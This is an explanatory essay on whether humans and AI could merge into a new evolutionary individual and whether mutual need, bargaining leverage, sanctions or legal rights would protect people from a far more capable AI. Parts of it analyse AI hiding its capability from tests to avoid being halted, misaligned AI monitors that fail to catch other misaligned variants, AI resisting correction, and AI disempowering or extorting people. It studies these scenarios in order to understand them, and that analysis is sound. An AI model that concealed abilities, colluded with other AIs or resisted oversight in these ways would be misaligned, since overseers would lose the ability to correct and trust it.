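Rainey expects that continued selection would favour bacteria whose interactions kept the mixture balanced. In computer models, such interactions evolved and kept working after the scaffold was removed. By analogy, people and their devices might come to depend on each other so much that no law would be needed to keep them together. The bacterial experiment does not show that a partnership can last without outside enforcement, because the researchers were still choosing the wells when it ended. They also had complete control over which wells survived, whereas parents could break the law or campaign to repeal it.

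Whoever controlled the copying would have great influence over later generations. Rainey worries that a state or a religious group could insert algorithms that steer people towards its own goals. He also asks whether a child should inherit AI from one parent or both. Judging by mitochondria, inheritance from one parent would probably work better because it limits conflict between rival copies.

### From a global network to a lineage

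In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Michael Hochberg of the University of Montpellier started from growing interdependence instead of a law. They imagined an AI, spread throughout the world's institutions, that would coordinate people's behaviour, memory and decisions while people supplied reproduction, energy and bodies. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists some early signs they point to. AI already influences whom people meet, which jobs they get and what education they receive, and people train the systems that then shape their behaviour.

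The global AI that Rainey and Hochberg imagined does not reproduce, so it is hard to see how selection would act on a combination of humans and AI. If the whole world shares one system, the combination has no rivals. According to Bownds's (2025) blog summary of their article, Rainey and Hochberg suggest that competition between cultures could become competition between cultures combined with AI. These combinations would be rivals, but for selection to act on them, each would still have to produce others like itself.

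Rainey addressed this problem in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026). In an autogenic transition, the new component arises within a lineage, as AI arises from human work, instead of joining from outside. Contagious cancers are a partial precedent. In dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, tumour cells have escaped the animal they arose in and now spread between hosts as separate lineages. These cancers remain harmful, but a lineage that arises within a group and exploits it can also become useful to the group. In experiments with microbes, mutant cells that had exploited a simple group went on to start new groups, much as eggs and sperm produce new bodies.

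Rainey sets out three routes by which AI might become part of a new individual:

- **AI that persists without reproducing.** Developers retrain and update the system, so it keeps its improvements without leaving offspring. It can change which people thrive, but the human–AI combination does not reproduce. Today's large language models broadly fit this description.
- **AI that forms its own lineages.** AI systems copy themselves, vary and evolve, and some become tied to people. The combination can reproduce if the partners' lineages stay together, but their interests may conflict, so they would need safeguards such as sanctions or partner choice. Boudry and Müller and colleagues disagree about how close AI is to evolving in this way.
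- **AI that children inherit.** Each child receives an AI shaped by its parents' use, as in the 2023 example. The combination then has parents and offspring of its own. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate.

The global network of 2025 follows the route in which the human–AI combination does not reproduce. Rainey now treats such a network as a possible scaffold because it could create conditions in which selection begins to act on people and AI together. *Individuality Through Ecology* likewise suggests that one partner in an egalitarian transition can act as the scaffold for another. Rainey's borderline case is a society that lets people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI. Their reproductive success would depend on the AI, but the AI would leave no offspring.

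### Firms that copy themselves

Firms, like families, might reproduce with AI. They vary and compete, but they rarely produce new firms that closely resemble them, because so much of a firm's knowledge is in the heads of its staff. Rainey suggests that if a firm's routines, training and decision-making were stored in an AI system, someone could copy the system to a new place and recruit new people to work with it. This would create a descendant firm that resembled its parent.

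Competition could then favour the firms whose AI most reliably produced successful copies. Rainey expects that such firms would hire, train and keep people according to how well they followed the AI's routines. No one would have to intend this, because a firm whose staff often overruled its AI would pass on its methods less faithfully than one whose staff complied.

Restaurant chains already do something like this with a detailed manual, though managers still have to interpret it. But if head office owns every branch and updates all of them at once, the firm has grown without reproducing. Selection can act on the copies only if they differ and succeed or fail separately.

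The people in these firms would also be in a different position from children who inherit an AI. Each new firm recruits its own workers, so they resemble a symbiont that hosts pick up from their surroundings. Workers can leave a bad firm if they have somewhere else to go, but a firm can prosper by wearing people out as long as it can replace them.

### In the mitochondrion's position

Rainey's most troubling claim is that humans could end up like mitochondria, essential to the new individual but subordinate within it. The argument has six steps:

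1. People and AI form combinations that vary, reproduce and pass on their traits.
2. Selection then favours combinations that do well as a whole, whatever this means for their parts.
3. In every known transition of this kind, the parts have lost autonomy.
4. They need not lose it equally. In the complex cell, one partner gave rise to the nucleus, which took control, and the other became the mitochondrion.
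5. Control can go to whichever part is best placed to coordinate reproduction, development and the flow of information. In a human–AI combination, that part could be the AI.
6. Selection does not take account of which part created the other, so having invented AI would give people no protection.

Nothing yet meets the condition in the first step. The second step requires selection between combinations to be strong enough to overcome competition within them. Selection was that strong in the bacterial experiment because researchers removed half of the wells every two days, but few human institutions fail at that rate.

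The third step is less informative than it sounds. Biologists speak of a new individual only when formerly independent units have given up much of their independence, so every case on the list involves such a loss. The list shows what a completed merger would involve, but not that a growing partnership will become one.

The complex cell shows that a merger can leave one partner in charge, but how that happened is much less clear. Rao (2026), in *Our Eukaryotic Moment*, also compares people to mitochondria and AI to the nucleus, but notes that biologists don't know whether the nucleus or the mitochondrion appeared first. Without that history, the cell is a poor guide to which partner would take control in another merger. Unlike mitochondria, people could also reverse some of their losses.

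The fifth step is more plausible for firms than for families. An AI that stores a firm's methods, trains its staff and sets up its branches already does most of the coordinating, whereas in Rainey's example of the family, people still decide whether to have children and could decide what to copy.

The last step is correct about selection but leaves out what people can do before selection takes effect. Unlike the ancestors of mitochondria, people can choose whether children inherit an AI, who may alter it and whether firms may copy themselves without human approval. Having created AI protects people only if they make these choices in time, and Rainey warns that they may not notice the need, because it is easy to keep treating a component as a tool when it started out as one.

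The argument may even be too optimistic in one respect. Mitochondria have remained essential to nearly all complex cells because those cells have no good substitute for them, but the six steps don't guarantee that an AI-led combination would keep needing people.

### Would a merger be bad?

Hochberg takes a calmer view, saying in the Max Planck Institute's 2025 statement that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because in many earlier transitions the parts lost some autonomy but formed more complex and stable forms of life. However, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), he and Rainey find it hard to predict whether a transition would be adaptive, and they want people to steer towards cooperation while keeping their ability to act for themselves.

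Hochberg is right that losing some autonomy need not be a disaster. People accept such losses when they marry, join an orchestra or obey traffic laws. But they can judge what they get in return, and they can often leave. A combination of humans and AI could be very stable and still leave people miserable, with no way out.

*Cognition spaces* (2026) raises the related worry that human–AI pairs could become a new unit of selection, under pressures that are increasingly hard to understand in terms of human values. Ideas once had to exist in human minds and institutions, which limited how far they could diverge from human interests. The paper suggests that AI loosens this limit.

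A working group at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, considered the more hopeful side on 17 and 18 September 2026, when it met to discuss symbiogenesis, in which organisms combine to create new forms of life. The organisers were James Evans of the University of Chicago, Benjamin Bratton of the University of California, San Diego, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Alice Guan of Google. Agüera y Arcas had already published a book on life and intelligence. According to Harvard Law School's *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), the book draws on artificial-life experiments suggesting that symbiogenesis can play a central role in evolution.

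In the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?*, Evans said that symbiogenesis offers a way to think of AI as something that "in some sense becomes part of us", instead of a master or a tool. The group included biologists, philosophers, computer scientists, social scientists and a historian of science fiction. It plans to write a position paper, and some members are seeking funding for research on new combinations of human and machine intelligence.

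Evans considers the approach promising, but the meeting produced no evidence that such combinations would be good for people. Google partly funded the meeting and employs two of its four organisers. A company that sells AI has an obvious interest in the idea that AI should become part of its customers. That interest is a reason to ask who would own the AI that people could no longer do without, though it does not make the idea wrong.

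### Do partners have to merge to last?

Some people go further and argue that merger is the only lasting arrangement with very capable AI that still has a place for humans. They reach this conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. If AI is an enemy, one side eventually wins. If it is a tightly controlled tool, competition pushes companies to give it more freedom. If some people isolate it, others who use it more fully overtake them. If it rules, people lose any means of protecting themselves. That leaves a merger in which AI and human institutions depend on each other to function, as cells and mitochondria do.

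This argument is right that permanent human control will be hard to maintain if it makes its users slower or poorer than their rivals. A merger might also reduce the temptation for either side to exploit the other, because each would suffer if the other failed.

Figs and their wasps have lasted without becoming single organisms, and so have land plants and their root fungi, which contradicts the claim that only merged partners last. The list of alternatives therefore omits an important one, in which the partners stay separate and safeguards such as sanctions or a choice of partners limit exploitation. Mergers can also end, as they did in the cicadas that replaced *Hodgkinia* and the cells that lost their mitochondria.

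Competition is also a problem for the merger itself. Suppose designers make AI dependent on people by requiring human approval for every large payment. A company that drops the requirement can act faster than its rivals, just as a company that loosens its control over an AI tool can. Anyone who thinks competition will destroy human control has to explain why this dependence would survive. If regulators could protect the approval rule from competition, they might be able to do so without a merger.

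Merging also has the disadvantage that the partners can no longer switch. A plant with several fungi can send more sugar to a better one, but a cell cannot replace its mitochondria. People who merged with an AI would give up the threat of leaving, which may be one of their better protections against a bad partner.

### Slow parents and fast software

No human–AI combination yet reproduces in the way Rainey's argument requires. According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), his paper sets out how to recognise a merger but does not predict one. Heavy use of AI, however widespread, is not enough. The combinations would have to differ from one another, produce others like themselves and succeed or fail because of traits they pass on.

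Human generations are a further obstacle for families. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 per cent of people have an inherited AI with a trait that leads them to raise 10 per cent more children than others, and that every child keeps it. The ratio of people with the trait to people without it grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. It has to rise from 1:99 to 1:1 before half the population has the trait, which takes

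ln(99) / ln(1.1) ≈ 48 generations

At 25 years per generation, that is about 1,200 years. AI developers replace their models within months.

Children would also have to keep what they inherited. If more than one in 11 replaced it with a newer product that lacked the trait, the trait would become rarer despite its 10% advantage, because 1.1 × 10/11 = 1. A company could undo the inheritance even faster by giving every device the same update. To prevent this, the law in Rainey's example would have to protect old family systems from better replacements, which few parents would welcome.

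Rainey expects AI's ability to learn and respond to speed up the growth of dependence. That could happen within a single lifetime, but it would happen through learning or habit, which don't require selection on families. The objection about slow generations applies much less to firms, which can copy an AI system in a day and close a failing branch within a year. If a new individual of this kind ever forms, it is therefore more likely to form in a firm than in a family.

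### One individual, or one mind?

Even a human–AI combination that reproduced as a unit might not think as a unit. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that many biological groups are evolutionary individuals without being cognitive ones. Conversely, a person and an AI could come to think very closely together without having shared offspring.

Shi distinguishes five levels of integration. At the first, a person uses AI for a task and could stop without changing how they think. At the second, which is common today, AI regularly organises or retrieves information, but the person still sets the goals and judges the results. At the third, which Shi considers emerging, the person and the AI develop lasting routines in which each responds to the other. At the fourth, which Shi considers possible in some AI agents and workflows, they develop a shared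 record that shapes what both do later.

At the highest level, the person and the AI would together maintain memories of events, use them in many kinds of thinking, and revise them in line with the person's goals. Shi says nobody has established this. An AI can be indispensable without reaching this level, just as a driver may be lost without a navigation system that remains outside the driver's mind.

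Researchers could look for the highest level by following people and their AI systems over time. For example, a person might correct an AI's record of a quarrel, and the corrected record might later change how the person remembers it. If the person and the AI also both used that memory to plan, converse and judge what to do next, and the person could still correct it, that would be evidence of a shared mind. If the person only consulted the record more and more often, that would be evidence of dependence.

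If humans and AI merged without sharing a mind, each person would still have their own experiences and interests. People could fare badly while the combination thrived, and they could still disagree with what it did. Shi would also hold people and their institutions responsible for the combination's decisions unless separate evidence showed that the AI had the control and moral competence to bear that responsibility.

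## Would mutual need protect humans from a far more capable AI?

People and AI could need each other even if they stay separate, and many writers hope that this need will keep the relationship good for both. Three of them give reasons that don't require the AI to care about people. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that people who remain indispensable to production keep their bargaining power. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to stay subservient, however intelligent it becomes, because people set its goals. Robin Hanson, another economist, relies on laws that all parties accept, under which people could live off what they own.

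Mohseni argues that such hopes fail as AI becomes more capable. His argument has six steps:

1. A mutualism between people and AI lasts only as long as people are better off than they were before AI. This is true by definition.
2. People are better off than before only if they have enough leverage over the AI or the AI is sufficiently aligned with them. Mohseni proves this within a mathematical model.
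3. As AI becomes more capable, people lose that leverage. He assumes this.
4. From then on, the mutualism lasts only as long as the AI remains sufficiently aligned. This follows from the first three steps.
5. The AI remains aligned only as long as misaligned variants are reliably sanctioned. He proves this on the assumption that variants spread faster if they keep more resources for themselves.
6. From then on, the mutualism lasts only as long as those sanctions are reliable. This follows from the fourth and fifth steps.

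People have leverage if the AI needs something they supply, or if they can impose a large enough cost on it.

### What a bargain guarantees

Suppose a village catches 100 fish a week from its lake until a company arrives with bigger boats. If they cooperate, they can catch 300 a week between them. If they don't reach a deal, the company fishes anyway, catching 160 and leaving the village with 40. Cooperation therefore adds 100 fish. If they split that gain equally, the village gets 90 and the company gets 210. Both get more than they would without a deal, but the village gets 10 fewer than it did before the company came.

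The village's disagreement point, or how well it would do if bargaining failed, is 40. Its no-interaction baseline, or how well it would do if the company did not exist, is 100. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers settle on the division that maximises the product of their gains over their disagreement points, which here means an equal split of the extra fish. His theory does not guarantee that the village will do at least as well as its baseline.

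Biologists call a relationship mutualism only if both parties do better than they would without interacting, so a fair and peaceful bargain can still fail to qualify. The algae in Law and Dieckmann's model would have done best in a world without hosts, which puts them in much the same position as the village.

If a bargain between people and AI failed, the AI could leave people with less than they had before without attacking anyone, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

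### The model

Mohseni's model has one unit of resources to divide. People get a share *x*, and the AI gets the rest. In a version where AI makes resources in human hands five times as productive, the human payoff is

*u*_H(*x*) = 1 − *e*^(−5*x*)

Before AI, people had all the resources but used them a fifth as productively, so their baseline payoff, *b*_H, was 1 − *e*^(−1), or about 0.632. They now reach the same payoff when 5*x* = 1, so the share that leaves them as well off as before, *x*_h, is 0.2.

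The AI has a goal of its own, and its capability, *κ*, is how much progress it makes towards that goal with each unit of resources. It may also need people. If people get at least a share *x̄*, enough to sustain the labour, institutions and infrastructure they contribute, the AI is fully productive. If they get less, it keeps only a fraction *θ* of its productivity. This fraction is its independence: 0 means that it can do nothing without people, and 1 means that it loses nothing without them. The AI's output is therefore

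- *κ*(1 − *x*) if people get at least *x̄*
- *θκ*(1 − *x*) if they get less

Finally, alignment, *α*, is the weight the AI gives to the human payoff:

AI's payoff = (1 − *α*) × its output + *α* × *u*_H(*x*)

An AI with an *α* of 0 rewards people only for what they contribute. Mohseni's model requires only that the AI behave as if it had goals, which may or may not conflict with people's. Mohseni makes no claim about what AI systems feel or want.

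### What exchange can do without alignment

An AI with no alignment can take everything and produce *κθ* without human help. If it instead gives people a share *x* that is large enough to sustain their contribution, it produces *κ*(1 − *x*). It gains from the exchange only if

*κ*(1 − *x*) > *κθ*, which means *x* < 1 − *θ*

People gain only if *x* is greater than *x*_h. A share that benefits both therefore exists only if

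*θ* < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*_h)

Suppose *x̄* is 0.05. Since *x*_h is 0.2, exchange can benefit both sides only while the AI's independence is below 0.8. At an independence of 0.5, any share between 0.2 and 0.5 would benefit both. At 0.9, the AI would give up at most 0.1, which leaves people with a payoff of about 0.39, below the 0.63 they had before AI.

This condition doesn't depend on the AI's capability. An AI that became a thousand times as capable but stayed just as dependent on people would still be willing to give up the same share, because cooperation would multiply its output by the same factor as before. The exchange ends if the AI becomes too independent. The limit on independence rises if AI makes people more productive. If resources in human hands became 20 times as productive, *x*_h would fall to 0.05 and the limit on *θ* would rise to 0.95. But no gain in human productivity is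 enough at full independence, because an AI that doesn't care about people then loses output on everything it leaves them.

The condition shows only that a good deal is possible. The deal the parties reach also depends on bargaining power, which in the model covers advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to an offer. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power can limit people to their disagreement payoff, or to the payoff from *x̄* if that is higher. Suppose a breakdown would leave people with 0.316, half of what they had before AI. A share of 0.05 would give them only 0.221, so they end up with 0.316, even if the AI cannot produce anything without them. They accept because refusing would leave them no better off.

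Bargaining power can therefore end a mutualism well before independence does. Mohseni traces an illustrative path along which AI gains capability, independence and bargaining power together. On this path, a deal that benefits both sides remains possible until independence reaches about 0.67, but people fall below their baseline once it reaches about 0.34.

Threats are the other source of leverage. Let *γ* be the fraction of the AI's potential output that people could destroy if bargaining failed. A fully independent AI with no alignment will leave people above their baseline only if *γ* is greater than *x*_h, so in this example people would have to be able to destroy more than a fifth of its output. If people could destroy at most 2 units, *γ* would be 0.4 for an AI with a capability of 5, but only 0.02 for one with a capability of 100. An arrangement based only on threats could still leave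 people better off than before, but it would not be a mutualism, because the AI would do better if people did not exist.

The model doesn't show that people will lose either kind of leverage. AI would stop depending on people if it could do all their work and robots could make and maintain the computers it runs on, but it might always depend on them if the economy kept producing new tasks that only people could do. People would keep the power to threaten AI if the damage they could do grew as fast as its capability.

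### How much alignment would be enough?

Once the AI is fully independent, it leaves people a share only because it cares about them. Giving them *x*_h costs it *κx*_h of output and raises their payoff from 0 to *b*_H. It prefers this to keeping everything only if

*α* × *b*_H ≥ (1 − *α*) × *κx*_h, which means *α* ≥ *κx*_h / (*κx*_h + *b*_H)

This minimum follows from the definition of mutualism and holds under any theory of bargaining. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power needs to be even more aligned, because it stops giving once it values keeping the next unit of resources more than the benefit that unit would bring people. The table shows both requirements for the same example.

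| AI capability (*κ*) | Minimum alignment under any bargain | Alignment needed if the AI has nearly all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

The individual numbers mean little because they depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs. The trend towards 1, which is perfect alignment, holds whatever the units, but it depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. This is the assumption that the value an AI gets from extra resources grows without limit compared with their value to people.

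The minimum alignment would stop rising if AI made people more productive as fast as it became more capable. For example, if capability rose from 10 to 100 while resources in human hands went from five to 50 times as productive, people would need a share of only 0.02, and the minimum alignment would still be 0.76. Mohseni doubts that this could continue, because there is a limit to how much technology can reduce the land, food and energy people need.

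He also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of assumptions, once with the value of the AI's goal growing with capability and once without. An alignment of 0.9 or more was necessary in about 42 per cent of the cases with growth and in none of those without it. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not forecasts, but they show how much the need for near-perfect alignment depends on the AI's goals being insatiable. The limits on exchange do not depend on that assumption.

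An AI may also be less aligned than it appears, because it may have learned to care about something measurable, such as people's approval, that only partly tracks their welfare. An AI with a nominal alignment of 0.97 behaves like one with an alignment of 0.94 if half the weight it puts on people goes to a part of the measure that their welfare doesn't affect.

### Promises that a stronger party need not keep

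People may have reason to keep an AI dependent on them even if both sides could gain from its independence. Suppose today's arrangement is worth 60 to people and 40 to the AI. Further development would raise the total from 100 to 300, but would also make the AI strong enough to limit people's share to 50. People would then do better to halt development, although a later split of 100 for people and 200 for the AI would leave both sides better off than they are today. The AI could promise people the 100, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger.

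Political scientists call this a commitment problem and use it to explain why a declining state may start a war while it can still win. In Mohseni's version, people halt development when they expect the later bargain to be worse than the present one. If the AI could make a binding commitment in advance, people would halt development only when no later division could benefit both sides.

Some alignment can make people more likely to halt AI development that could have benefited both sides. In one computed example, the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100, and Mohseni varies how independent it becomes and how much bargaining power it gains. With no alignment, people halt such development in 65 per cent of the resulting situations. With an alignment of 0.8, they do so in 86 per cent, because the AI already treats them well and they have more to lose. The figure falls to 43 per cent at 0.99 and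 to zero at 0.998.

A binding promise would therefore be valuable, but it would have to constrain an AI that might later outthink whoever enforced it. People are also more likely to get good terms while they can still halt AI development.

People would need to know when to use their power to halt an AI. Suppose that they halt any AI they know to be highly capable, and that being allowed to continue is worth 10 to the AI. If tests detect hidden ability 30 per cent of the time, hiding it has an expected value of 7, so the AI gains by hiding it if the drawbacks of doing so total less than 7. This also applies to an aligned AI that values being allowed to continue. If highly capable AIs are rare enough for people to keep trusting test results that show weak ability, every highly capable AI in this model hides its ability. Hiding it is then not evidence of misalignment, and a rule that halts AI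 for its capability alone encourages concealment.

### Keeping a population of AIs aligned

So far, the AI has been a single party. In practice there will be many models, and some may spread faster than others. Suppose that aligned variants leave people a share *x*_a of the resources they control, misaligned variants leave nothing, and each variant grows in proportion to what it keeps. Generosity then slows a variant's growth, and misaligned variants spread if

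expected sanction < *x*_a

As with cheating wasps, the expected sanction is the chance of detection multiplied by the loss if detected. The saving from not helping is *x*_a, the share that aligned variants leave to people. If *x*_a is 0.2, aligned variants keep 0.8. Misaligned variants leave people nothing, but an expected sanction of 0.3 reduces their share to 0.7, so they die out.

This protection can fail if the monitors are AIs from the same population. In the model, misaligned monitors never catch anyone, so when a fraction *z* of the population is misaligned, the expected sanction falls to 0.3 × (1 − *z*), which is below 0.2 when *z* is more than one third. Misaligned variants therefore die out if they start as a fifth of the population, where the expected sanction is 0.24, but take over if they start as two fifths, where it is 0.18. Monitors from outside the population would remove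 this tipping point.

One very well-aligned AI would not solve the problem. If several AIs care about people, each would rather that another AI gave up resources for human welfare. The AIs that give less keep more and grow faster. Mohseni proves that if any AI with resources is insufficiently aligned, the human share eventually falls to *x*_h or lower.

These results depend on the assumption that keeping resources helps a variant spread. Today, a model can gain resources by serving its customers well, and developers can retire a misaligned model, which counts as a sanction here. The assumption would fit better if AI systems owned resources and no longer needed customers or developers.

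### Who would have the leverage?

Even if AI depends heavily on human work, most people may have no leverage, because partner choice can favour the AI. Suppose that AI needs people to maintain its data centres and that ten identical firms can do it. The firms can undercut one another until the chosen firm gets no more than it would have had without a deal. The AI could then pay very little for maintenance, even if it would lose nearly everything without it.

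A group keeps its leverage only if the AI cannot replace it, either because the group alone controls something essential, such as the supply of advanced chips, or because all the suppliers bargain together. Competition among AIs for human cooperation can raise people's share, but never above 1 − *θ*, because no AI will give up more than that cooperation is worth to it. Copies of one model might not compete with each other.

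Mohseni works out an example in which 5 per cent of people control what the AI depends on. This elite stays above its baseline with no alignment until the AI's independence exceeds 0.92. To stay above theirs, everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 when independence is 0.5, and 0.96 when it is 0.9. But he built much of this gap into the example by giving the majority less bargaining power and more to lose from a breakdown. If the majority had the elite's advantages, it would need no alignment at an independence of 0.5. The example still shows that average human welfare could rise while most people became worse off. It also shows that control over chips protects the public only if those who have it use it for the public's benefit.

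### Would comparative advantage keep people valuable?

Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, gives the best-known reason to expect people to stay useful, which is comparative advantage. He accepts that AI may become better than people at every task. But the amount of AI is limited, so using it for one task means giving up another. People can still earn a living from the tasks where using AI would be most wasteful.

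Suppose an AI can produce 100 units of research or 10 of maintenance with an hour of computing, while a person can produce 1 unit of research or 5 of maintenance in an hour. The AI is better at both. But if it does 10 units of maintenance itself, it gives up 100 units of research, and a person could do the same maintenance in two hours. The AI therefore gains by hiring the person for anything less than 100 units of research, and the person may be glad to accept much less.

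The argument fails if people use up the resource that limits the AI. Suppose the energy and land that keep the worker alive for those two hours could instead run three more hours of computing. The AI would gain 300 units of research by taking those resources and only 100 by hiring the worker. Smith noted this exception. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, likewise argue that people can expect to keep their advantage if AI is short of chips, which people don't need to live, but not if it is short of energy, which people do need.

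We can also infer little from comparative advantage about how much people would earn. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one or keeps pay above a certain level. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that the gains could go mostly to the owners of capital. In Mohseni's terms, comparative advantage implies that *θ* is below 1, but a mutualism needs 1 − *θ* to exceed *x*_h, which means human work has to be worth more to the AI than the resources people need to stay above their baseline.

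Smith's claim was also weaker than many readers thought. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he called good jobs for most people "possible — perhaps even likely", as quoted in IC² Institute's *Will AI Really Replace Our Jobs?* When he reposted the essay two years later, he stressed that he had never said they were certain.

### Would a powerful AI have any reason to harm people?

In *Consider granting AIs freedom* and the discussion that followed, Barnett (2024) argues that as people matter less to the economy, harming them becomes easier but also less useful. Few people today have any reason to fight hunter-gatherers, who pose no threat to their plans, but that would change if hunter-gatherers controlled the world's major governments.

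Barnett considers the objection that AI might treat people as people treat wild animals, destroying their habitat without meaning harm. He thinks people would fare better because they can negotiate and make agreements, and because they might enhance their own abilities. AIs might also protect weaker agents in case they one day became the weaker ones. Even if AIs extorted people, he doubts that people would end up worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much wealth.

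Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Barnett that a negotiated settlement can itself be extortion. If AIs don't care about people, they could all gain by agreeing to take what people own. People might then make concessions to avoid conflict, but the AIs would demand more as people had less to offer and conflict became less risky for the AIs. Byrnes also doubts that norms would restrain them. Most people follow norms because they want to fit in, and the few who don't are surrounded by others who will punish them. A society in which every agent followed norms only out of self-interest would need much stronger enforcement.

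Mohseni agrees with part of Barnett's case. If an AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from people, they would keep what they already had even if bargaining failed. The relationship would no longer be a mutualism, but it would not have to harm anyone. Hunter-gatherers, similarly, are safest where nobody else wants their land. Mohseni and Barnett therefore disagree mostly about whether AI would want the resources people live on.

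Barnett's point about wealth is weaker. A larger economy makes it cheaper to keep people comfortable, but it doesn't give an indifferent AI a reason to spend even a little on them. Growth can protect people only while the AI still needs their work. During that time, even a hard bargain leaves them no worse off if the share the AI must give them to keep them working is worth at least as much as what they had before.

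People may also want more than comfort. If they value being able to correct the AI, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power must care about them enough to accept correction. In Mohseni's model, this requires

*α* ≥ *ρg* / (*ρg* + *c*)

Here *c* is the weight people put on control, *ρ* is the chance that they would use full control to correct the AI, and *g* is how much the AI values its goal, up to 1. If *c* is 0.3, *ρ* is 0.6 and *g* is 1, the AI needs an alignment of at least 0.67. If better oversight raises *ρ* to 0.9, the requirement rises to 0.75, because the AI has more to lose by submitting to oversight. The requirement applies even to an AI whose goals are easily satisfied, although it does not approach 1 as capability grows.

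### Could legal rights make peace pay?

Salib and Goldstein start from a darker picture, in which each side can try to disempower the other permanently. They give the outcomes these illustrative payoffs:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000 instead of the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked. Threatening the AI with legal penalties would not help, because it already expects people to shut it down or retrain it, and a penalty could not leave it worse off.

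A right not to be deleted might not help either. Such a right transfers value from people to the AI, and people may later want to take it back. The transfer may also be too small to work. If an attack on a passive opponent is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, for example, people would have to leave the AI at least 1,000 and keep at least 3,000 themselves to prevent a conflict, but there is less than 4,000 to divide.

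Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. People might then provide computing power in exchange for a new vaccine. In their model, each side gains 3 from every trade, so after 1,667 trades each has more than the 5,000 it could have seized by attacking. An AI with property also has something to lose, so courts can punish it for fraud or violence.

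The gains from trade have to arrive soon enough to make attacking the worse choice. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and suggest that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each trade is worth only a fraction *d* of the one before, their total value can never exceed 3 / (1 − *d*), which is above 5,000 only if *d* is greater than 0.9994. With one trade a day, a party that discounted the future by more than about 20 per cent a year would still do better to attack. Larger or more frequent trades would allow for steeper discounting.

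Trade must also have no foreseeable end. If people expected the AI to stop needing them and then attack, they would have a reason to attack first, which is the commitment problem again. Even in the most favourable version of the model, each side should attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein think granting rights early could help by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

They cite evidence that trade promotes peace among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict, and in a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But they also describe how the Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent, even though this damaged the country's trade. The Inquisition kept the assets, and others bore much of the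 damage. Gains from trade therefore protect a weaker party best when anyone able to rob it would also lose from doing so.

Salib and Goldstein concede that these rights will not protect people who have nothing left to offer, and they set aside AI powerful enough to reliably defeat humanity. Their disagreement with Mohseni is therefore largely about how long people will have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein also compare trade with war, while Mohseni compares it with life before AI. A legal order could prevent war and still leave people poorer than they were before AI.

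Laws that still bound AI would protect people after they had lost their leverage, but someone would have to enforce those laws. If another AI enforced them, people's safety would depend on how much that AI cared about them. If the restraint were built into the AI itself, it would be a form of alignment. If AI remained an obedient tool, people's safety would depend on whoever controlled it.

### What about unequal partners that last?

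Mitochondria seem to be a counterexample, since they have survived for more than a billion years inside cells that control them. Mohseni replies that very unequal partnerships last for one of two reasons. In some, the stronger partner still needs the weaker one, and the partnership fails when that need ends, as happened with the mitochondria of *Monocercomonoides* and with American farm horses. In others, the stronger partner controls the weaker one's reproduction, as people do with cattle, and the weaker one survives under conditions the stronger one sets.

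These cases support the hope that need protects a weaker partner for as long as the need lasts. In nature, that can be a very long time, because a cell can replace its mitochondria only through a rare accident. A highly capable AI could deliberately look for substitutes for human work, as the companies that build AI already do.

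## Which of the stabilising conditions could humans supply?

AI companies are openly trying to need people less. OpenAI aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026, announced that month that it had succeeded, and hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If AI's need for people is fading, people will have to rely more on the other things that keep biological partners cooperating: a choice of partners, sanctions, a shared future and control over reproduction. People have much more of some of these than of others, and which people have them also varies.

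### What does AI still need from people?

OpenAI's staff still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model, according to the company's September report *Research acceleration* (2026). High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the company's coding agents produced. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes involved at least one human intervention.

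OpenAI's November report, also called *Research acceleration*, estimates that the share of delegated tasks the agents finished without help rose between March and October, from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks also changed, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Success also varied by type of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a rate of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

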